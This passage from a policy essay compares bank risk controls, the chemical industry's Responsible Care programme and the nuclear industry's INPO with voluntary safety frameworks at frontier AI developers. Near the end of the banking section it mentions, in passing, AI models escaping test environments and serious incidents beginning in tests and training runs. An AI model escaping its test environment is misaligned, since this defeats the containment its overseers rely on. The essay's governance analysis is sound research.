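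Other critics don't want the companies to write the rules at all. After Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked why the industry should police itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

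Anthropic's lobbying gives the sceptics some support. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin said it would override significant parts of state law and set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model. Amodei's November outline is much stronger on both points. Congress would still need to see the legal text, because a power to block "unacceptable" risks could be strong or nearly useless depending on how much the government had to prove.

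Mowshowitz supports most of what he has seen of the outline but doubts it would have enough force. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and who would decide whether they were good enough. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with an earlier OpenAI blueprint, which it said presents a sequence with unstated prerequisites as a list of obligations. Amodei's principles have the same weakness. A regulator can't block a dangerous training run until it has staff who understand the evidence, tests they trust and access to the company's unreleased models.

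Anthropic could adopt the waiting period it proposes before any of that happens. Its own waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest that Amodei wants the law to impose. Competition explains some of the difference. But Amodei presents even the 14 days as an experiment, which leaves Anthropic free to drop it.

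## Evidence from banks

Banks have set limits on their own risk for decades. Researchers can compare the controls a bank had before a crisis with what it lost during one, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Five controls come up repeatedly:

- A risk limit is the most risk that a trading desk, a division or the whole bank may take, usually expressed in dollars.
- Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 99% of days. A bank with a daily VaR of $100 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. VaR gives no indication of how much it will lose on those days.
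- A chief risk officer leads the staff who measure the bank's risks and challenge its traders and lenders.
- A board risk committee is a group of directors who review those risks on behalf of the whole board.
- A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its business with shareholders' money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors and other lenders do.

Regulators set banks' capital requirements, but banks mostly choose their own risk limits and decide how much authority to give the risk officer. Those two controls are therefore the closest equivalent to an AI developer's voluntary framework.

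### Do strong risk functions reduce risk?

Ellul and Yerramilli found in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) that American banks with stronger and more independent risk management before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (exposure to rare but very large losses), fewer bad loans and better share returns during it. They scored each bank on signs such as whether it had a chief risk officer, how much it paid that officer compared with the chief executive, and how often the board's risk committee met. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score also tended to precede lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

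In a 2010 version of the study, covering the 74 largest listed bank holding companies, Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself in different years. This rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks, such as one always having been more cautious than another. It is harder to rule out the effect of directors becoming more worried about risk. They may promote the risk officer and also tell the traders to hold less, so the bank's risk would fall even if the officer did nothing. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to correct for this kind of feedback statistically, and the result held. But Ellul's later review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), still treats establishing cause as a problem. The limited evidence it found suggests that a bank's wider governance determines how strong its risk function is.

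Whom the chief risk officer reports to also seems to matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied up to 372 American banks. Where the chief risk officer reported directly to the board instead of to the chief executive, the bank's shares lost less in the crisis and its return on equity was higher. More conventional signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly had no significant link to performance or were linked to worse performance.

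This is weaker evidence about cause, because it mainly compares different banks in a single crisis. Boards don't choose reporting lines at random, and a board that wants to hear directly from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways. The comparison also measures success by shareholders' returns. Protecting a bank's shareholders usually protects its depositors too, but an AI developer's shareholders might profit from a model that endangers other people.

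*Risk governance*, a study from Cranfield University, examines American banks whose boards, after regulators intervened, adopted formal practices for setting a risk appetite, meaning how much risk they wanted to take. These banks performed significantly better, and the practices were also strongly associated with tail risk. The findings only compare banks that adopted the practices with banks that did not.

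*The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2019) isolates cause better because it studies an unexpected decision by the Federal Reserve to supervise small banks less closely. After the decision, the banks' market value fell by 7% relative to the book value of their equity. Bisetti attributes the loss to higher spending on internal monitoring and to managers taking more for themselves. Internal controls could apparently replace some of the lost supervision, but they cost more and were less effective.

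### When banks measure their own risk

Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and regulators have used those estimates to set the banks' capital requirements. A bank that reports safer loans needs less capital. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) used records of individual loans to compare the estimates with actual defaults. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those that gained more from a low estimate underreported more.

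In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models predicted. A bank that expected 15 defaults among 1,000 loans, for example, would see 20 to 25. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by their models, which suggests that they knew these loans were riskier than the official figures implied.

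Trading desks show a similar pattern. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted how often banks lost more than their reported value-at-risk (VaR). When a bank's equity capital fell, it had substantially more of these violations the next quarter. In a 2014 draft, Begley and colleagues reported three times as many violations after a fall of one standard deviation.

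The capital rules help to explain why. In slides on the study, Begley and colleagues summarise the requirement for trading risk as:

capital charge = *k* × VaR

The multiplier *k* depends on the number of exceptions, which are days in the past year on which the bank lost more than its VaR. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, *k* was 3 for up to four exceptions and rose in steps to 4 for ten or more.

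Suppose a bank's true VaR is $100 million. If it reports this honestly, it needs 3 × 100 = $300 million of capital. If it reports $75 million, it needs only $225 million. Assuming its trading results follow a bell curve, it will then have about ten exceptions over the next year instead of two or three. The multiplier will rise to 4, and the requirement will return to 4 × 75 = $300 million. The bank gains nothing in the long run, but it puts off finding up to $75 million for several months, which is most valuable to a bank that is short of capital.

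Banks with little equity may simply be worse at measuring risk. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. Banks' behaviour changed with the benefit, which suggests they were responding to the incentive. Begley and colleagues also found that underreporting was more common when the whole financial system was under stress, which made the self-reported figures least informative when they mattered most.

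Houben (2018) points out in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk (Digest Summary)* that banking is too complex for regulators to do all the analysis themselves, which is partly why they accept these figures.

### How Lehman Brothers raised its own limit

Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in September 2008, had a control that resembled a stated risk tolerance. Its presentation *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005) defined risk appetite as the revenue the bank was "prepared to lose" in a year. Lehman compared its risk with a firm-wide limit every day. It assured its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in writing that this limit was a "binding constraint" it would never exceed.

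*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) reconstructs what happened at Lehman Brothers. The bankruptcy court appointed Valukas to investigate the bank's collapse, and his team reviewed about 34 million pages of documents.

| Date | Firm-wide limit | What Lehman did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2006 | $2.3 billion | Stopped enforcing a separate limit on the size of single deals, because it had cost the bank business |
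| End of 2006 | Raised to $3.3 billion | Changed how it calculated the limit, which added several hundred million dollars |
| May 2007 | $3.3 billion | Agreed to help buy Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings, and left the deal out of its measured risk for almost three months |
| September 2007 | Raised to $3.5 billion | Raised the limit after counting Archstone, but was soon over it again |
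| End of 2007 | Raised to $4.0 billion | Ended the breaches by raising the limit again |

Lehman's staff had seen the danger. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, wanted a limit of $2.6 or $2.7 billion for 2007, and the $3.3 billion figure was apparently a compromise with other senior managers. She also wanted to keep the limit on single deals, as did Alex Kirk, who ran the business it applied to, but the chief executive and two other executives overruled them.

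Lehman's risk managers said they had very little input into the Archstone deal, and nobody calculated in advance how it would affect the firm-wide limit. Lehman committed $2.3 billion of bridge equity, a temporary investment it planned to sell to others. By the time the deal closed in October, Lehman and its partners had sold only $71 million of their combined $4.6 billion.

Lehman's reasons for leaving the Archstone deal out of its risk figures were partly innocent. Its risk managers were trying to produce a stable estimate for an unusual kind of investment, and their first attempts gave results they considered unreasonable. But leaving the deal out meant treating its risk as zero, which was certainly wrong. A rough estimate would have shown at once that Lehman was over its limit.

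Lehman's stress tests, which estimated how much it would lose in a severe crisis, were similarly incomplete, leaving out commercial real estate and private equity, two of the businesses it was expanding. When staff added the missing investments to experimental tests in 2008, one test showed a possible loss of $13.4 billion, including $10.9 billion from those investments.

The board received incomplete information. In June 2007, management told directors that Lehman's average risk in the second quarter had been $2.6 billion, comfortably below the limit. Daily reports that month showed that risk had almost reached $3.3 billion, even excluding Archstone. Better figures might not have changed much, though. All the directors told Valukas that they had agreed with the growth strategy, and they generally said they would have liked to know more about the breaches but wouldn't necessarily have acted.

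By October 2007, the SEC had learned that Lehman was more than 20% over its newly raised limit, but it asked only whether staff had reported the breaches to the right people inside the bank. After the investment bank Bear Stearns nearly failed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed their own teams inside Lehman. "They gathered information. They monitored. But no agency regulated," Valukas (2010) told Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*. In June, for example, the SEC learned that Lehman was counting a $2 billion deposit as cash it could use freely. The SEC thought this was improper but didn't make Lehman stop or tell investors.

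Valukas concluded that Lehman would not have bought into Archstone if it had kept to its limits. This is unusually direct evidence about a control, since he could see both the rule and the decision it would have changed, though he doesn't blame the collapse on any single cause. He also found no good grounds for suing Lehman's managers over the breaches, because they had made business judgements in the expectation of profit and the limits "did not impose legal requirements on management".

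### How JPMorgan halved its measured risk

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out according to whether borrowers default. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because his positions were so large.

The JPMorgan unit exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit on four days in a row in January 2012, according to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, which immediately cut its measured risk by about half, so it was below its limit without having sold anything. JPMorgan later discovered that it had implemented the new model incorrectly, and went back to the old one.

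Forensic Legibility reports that the error halved the volatility fed into the model, and that people still dispute whether it was an accident. JPMorgan's own investigators traced it to a spreadsheet that divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct calculation is 10 / 105, or about 9.5%. The spreadsheet would have calculated 10 / 210, or about 4.8%.

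The unit exceeded its risk limits hundreds of times. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) found that managers, risk staff and traders routinely received reports of the breaches. A passage reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) describes the breaches as "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit". Traders and risk staff often disputed the accuracy of the risk measures and proposed changes that would lower the figures.

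Some of these objections may have been sincere. JPMorgan's analysts had concluded that the old VaR model overstated the risk, which is a good reason to replace a model. But the unit adopted the new model during a run of breaches, when it needed a lower number, and people are less likely to look for mistakes in a result they want. Journalists and other traders noticed the positions before JPMorgan's risk controls stopped them.

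### What carries over to AI developers

Lehman's executives could overrule Antoncic even though she had a senior title, a large staff and daily figures. Valukas told Congress that Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line, although SEC rules required it to be independent. His testimony and the study by Aebi and colleagues suggest that developers' risk officers should report to the board. At OpenAI, company leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic's policy doesn't specify who can dismiss its Responsible Scaling Officer. Reporting to the board helps only if the directors are willing to say no to managers, and Lehman's directors were as keen on growth as its managers were.

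The findings on self-measurement probably carry over best to AI developers, because they depend on a simple incentive. Banks underreported more when a low figure saved them more capital. AI developers judge whether their own models have met a threshold, and finding that a model has met one can delay a product worth far more than $75 million. Nobody has shown that developers' test results follow the same pattern, but it would be surprising if a pressure that affected closely supervised banks did not affect developers.

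Lehman moved its limit and JPMorgan changed how it measured risk, and both had an argument for doing so. Lehman's formula allowed more risk when the bank expected more revenue, and JPMorgan's analysts believed their model was too strict. A plausible explanation should therefore do little to reassure outsiders about a change made under pressure, such as Anthropic's edits to its AI research threshold as its models approached it.

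AI developers could reduce this problem by reporting results under both the old and new rules for a year or so. If JPMorgan had kept running both VaR models, the gap between them would have appeared every day, and somebody might have asked about it. Anthropic could have said in each Risk Report whether its models met both the previous and current versions of a threshold. This would take little work, and the company could still correct a bad rule.

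Lehman's experience is also relevant to METR's team inside Anthropic. The teams inside Lehman worked for government agencies, and the SEC had the authority to impose conditions on the bank, but they achieved very little because the SEC didn't use it. METR's staff have no such authority, but they can publish most of what they find. The SEC neither published its findings nor made Lehman publish them.

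### What banks have that AI developers lack

A bank can check its VaR against its actual profit or loss every trading day. If its 99% VaR is accurate, the chance of ten or more exceptions in 250 trading days is about 1 in 4,000, so a bank that has ten almost certainly has a bad model. Supervisors can detect this within a year, and the researchers who caught banks underreporting used the same kind of data.

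A developer can't check its estimate of catastrophic risk in this way. Suppose it estimates that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, but the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 90%, compared with 99% if the estimate were right. Ten years without one would therefore give outsiders almost no evidence about which figure is correct. Developers do have data on smaller events, such as jailbreaks and escapes from test environments, but they would need a reliable way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from that data.

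Banks also operate their internal limits under supervisors who can demand data and order changes, so it is risky to apply the studies of risk officers directly to AI. Because every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a regulator, their results show what a strong risk function adds to supervision but not what it would achieve alone. Bisetti's results suggest that it would achieve less without supervision.

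The capital requirement backs up both the limits and the supervisors, and banks can influence it but not rewrite it. American banking agencies proposed changes to it for banks of all sizes in March 2026, according to a post on Columbia Law School's blog, and the banks have to wait for the outcome. While Lehman was raising its own risk limit, its ratio of capital to risk fell from 18.2% in early 2006 to 10.5% in August 2007, close to the 10% minimum that the SEC required. Lehman could not change or waive that minimum, and its staff worried several times about falling below it. The bank later got some relief when the SEC changed the method of calculation.

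Capital also limits the damage when every other control fails. JPMorgan's shareholders absorbed the loss of $6.2 billion, and the bank still made a profit that year. An AI developer could hold capital or buy insurance against a data breach, but neither would undo a pandemic. A bank's owners usually bear its first losses, which gives them some reason to want a strong risk officer. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, however, would fall on people with no stake in the company.

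AI developers do have one advantage over banks. A large bank makes thousands of trades a day, too many for a risk officer to examine, while a frontier developer releases only a few major models a year. A committee could review each release in detail, but not the far more numerous tests and training runs in which the worst incidents of 2026 began.

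## Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry offers a closer test than banking of how well companies keep promises that no supervisor checks, because banks set their own risk limits under close supervision. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with Responsible Care, a set of rules that every member had to adopt.

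The rules consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. Companies had to run certain programmes but could choose their own targets. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the rules, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

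Many economists would expect such a programme to fail, because heavy polluters may join to hide among cleaner companies and members may formally adopt the rules without following them. Other scholars think that embarrassment among peers, new norms and shared expertise can change companies' behaviour even without penalties.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of the most toxic substances counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry.

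The companies that joined the programme tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sectors. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, though the yearly gap was small, about a ninth of a standard deviation in companies' annual changes.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. This method uses only the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore had good grounds for reporting that they found no benefit, but weaker grounds for saying that the programme did harm.

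Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so the study used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives Dow Chemical as an example. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs the company less. A Dow plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member company for a reason unrelated to that plant's own pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also used membership in the trade association before the programme existed as a reason for joining.

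They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline.

The method would produce a wrong estimate if pressure in New Jersey directly affected pollution in Louisiana. For example, if Dow had moved dirty production from its New Jersey plant to its Louisiana plant, the estimate would have counted the extra pollution as an effect of Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on their instruments, but these can't rule out every such effect.

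Neither study can show whether the industry as a whole would have been cleaner without the programme. In King and Lenox's data, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. One explanation they offer is that Responsible Care directed public attention towards the companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced pollution mainly among companies that had not joined it.

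Membership may also have protected companies from scrutiny. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice. A published risk framework could give an AI developer similar protection, especially if outsiders can't tell how well the company follows it.

### Accidents, and the effect of certification

Responsible Care seems to have worked much better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100.

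The exact size of the effect is therefore uncertain. The study also reports a larger fall, 5.75 per 100 plants, in the narrower category of accidents that the codes were meant to prevent. That category can fall by more than the total only if other accidents increased or the estimates are imprecise. But both methods show fewer accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

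One likely reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. If so, voluntary rules work better when they help a company avoid its own losses, and AI developers would have more reason to prevent the theft of their models than to prevent misuse that harms strangers.

The chemical industry later tried to fix the programme. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), Andrew King says that after some initial resistance to his findings, the industry changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members. Certification by an outside party became mandatory in 2005.

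Third-party certification doesn't appear to have helped much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Certification may still have had a benefit too small to detect.

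King is more optimistic. He cites research in which members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste, but it was published in 2005, too early to measure the effects of mandatory certification.

A certifier can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. If the standard requires only that a company have a pollution programme, a heavy polluter with good paperwork can pass. Anthropic's yearly outside review has the same limitation because it covers only procedure.

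### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. INPO went much further than the chemical industry did:

1. It sends a team to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch the operators work and look for weaknesses.
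2. It gives the plant a grade, which it keeps from the public.
3. It shows the grades to the companies' chief executives when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face everyone whose business that plant endangers.
4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. If a company still won't improve, INPO can go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

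Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title describes the position of nuclear companies after Three Mile Island, when another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

The chemical association also relied on embarrassment among chief executives, which it considered its most effective form of pressure. It held thousands of meetings a year where companies could discuss their problems. But its members graded themselves, and chief executives are less likely to be embarrassed by grades that their own staff wrote.

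Rees also stressed the role of the regulator, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to involve the commission in this way, probably because the companies knew that it could.

It is hard to say how much INPO improved nuclear safety. Every company with a nuclear plant joined, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this problem in a footnote about concentrated industries, where nearly all companies tend to adopt a programme at once. After Three Mile Island, the government also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades, and INPO, the tighter rules and the added experience could each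 have contributed.

The case for INPO therefore depends mostly on Rees's account of how it worked, while the case against early Responsible Care depends on data from thousands of plants. If the leading AI developers all adopted the same rules at once, the effect would be as hard to measure as INPO's.

### When companies follow through

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and fix them. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel compared industrial plants within this programme, all subject to the Clean Air Act, to see which kept their commitments to police themselves.

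Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Surveillance and threats are both forms of legal pressure, but a company that promises something under threat may only want the threat to go away, whereas regular inspections keep up the pressure long after the promise. Watching competitors also reassures a company that it won't lose business by being careful.

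Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their commitments. A companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that plants that had committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, but it found evidence of this only among plants with clean records.

The companion paper also found that regulators reduced their scrutiny of plants that had made the commitment. This saves inspectors' time when a plant is trustworthy, but if regulators relax whenever a company makes a promise, they remove some of the surveillance that made companies keep their word. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

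AI companies have made promises in both situations. Anthropic wrote its first policy before any law required one, which is a good sign on this evidence, but no regulator was inspecting Anthropic or its competitors closely at the time. The findings also suggest that governments should worry most about developers that have already neglected easy promises, such as publishing a system card.

### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

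The cases differ in four main ways. The column on Responsible Care describes the programme before its reforms.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Higher premiums and referral to the regulator | Fines, mostly small in the United States |
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Visits by INPO and staff from other plants | Outside evaluators at a few companies |
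| Shared liability | Shared reputation | Shared reputation, insurance and damages | Some shared reputation |
| Credible regulator | Enforced pollution law but not the codes | Could shut down a plant | No American agency that licenses models |

AI developers can't easily punish each other. American antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose, which is one reason the chemical association was so lenient with its members. Expulsion would also be a weak sanction in AI, because the expelled company could keep developing models under fewer rules. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, suggests that most companies may comply only if somebody coerces the minority who would otherwise free-ride. In AI, a government would probably have to do this.

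Inspection has improved more than the other conditions. METR's staff inside Anthropic come close to what King and Lenox call "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and don't share its interests. INPO's inspectors were insiders from other electricity companies, which worked partly because regulation had reduced competition between those companies. A plant manager wouldn't lose customers by showing them how the control room worked. OpenAI would be unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers inspect its training methods, so AI needs inspectors from outside the industry, but few people outside it have the necessary experience.

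King and Lenox could check the chemical companies' claims because the law required every large plant to report its emissions in the same way. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. There is no equivalent public database for AI developers. California requires them to report critical incidents, but to compare the companies' safety, researchers would also need a record of ordinary activity, such as how many risky evaluations each company runs.

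### Sharing the cost of an accident

Nuclear companies share financial liability as well as a reputation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law, all reactor operators must contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how the others run their plants.

AI developers have no such arrangement. An accident at one company can bring scrutiny to the others, as when OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. An accident can also help the other companies if customers leave the one responsible. Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when a whole industry bears the consequences of failure, individual companies are tempted to leave the work of preventing it to others.

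A shared fund could make that temptation worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one of five developers has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is:

0.02 × $50 billion = $1 billion a year

Suppose a developer creates a risk with an expected cost of $1 billion a year. If it has to pay the full cost, it should be willing to spend up to $1 billion a year to remove the risk. If five companies share the cost equally through a fund, it should be willing to spend only up to $200 million, because the other four will pay the rest. Those four can expect to lose $800 million a year between them, which gives them a strong reason to inspect the careless company and make it change. But if they can't inspect or put pressure on it, the fund only lowers what the company pays for being careless. A shared fund for AI would need inspections and premiums based on the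 results, as the nuclear industry has.

### A regulator that can stop a company

Nuclear plant operators knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a reactor. Current AI laws mostly let governments punish a company after a breach. A court could order a developer to change its practices, but that would take much longer than a decision by an agency that already has inspectors and the power to stop work.

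Regulators should find it easier to oversee a smaller number of companies. Small groups also cooperate more easily, because each member has more to gain from the group's success. King and Lenox think this is why a large company such as Du Pont would support Responsible Care even if smaller companies contributed little. The leading AI developers are in a similar position, since a disaster caused by any of them could bring harsh regulation on them all. Unlike Du Pont, they compete with rivals who could overtake them within months.

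AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so INPO could apply lessons from one plant at the next before the technology had changed. Several tests that AI developers relied on stopped being informative within a year or two. An AI inspectorate would have to rewrite its standards constantly, and inspectors who learned their job on one generation of models could miss the dangers of the next.

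Rivalry between states may be the largest difference between nuclear power and AI. If the American government closes a nuclear plant, no foreign company can take its customers, and other power stations can usually replace the lost electricity. If it stops an AI developer, officials may fear that a Chinese company will take the lead. Developers know this, so they may doubt that the government would ever use a power to stop them, even if Congress created one. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments to stop developers under the same conditions would make the threat more believable, provided each could check what the other's companies were doing.
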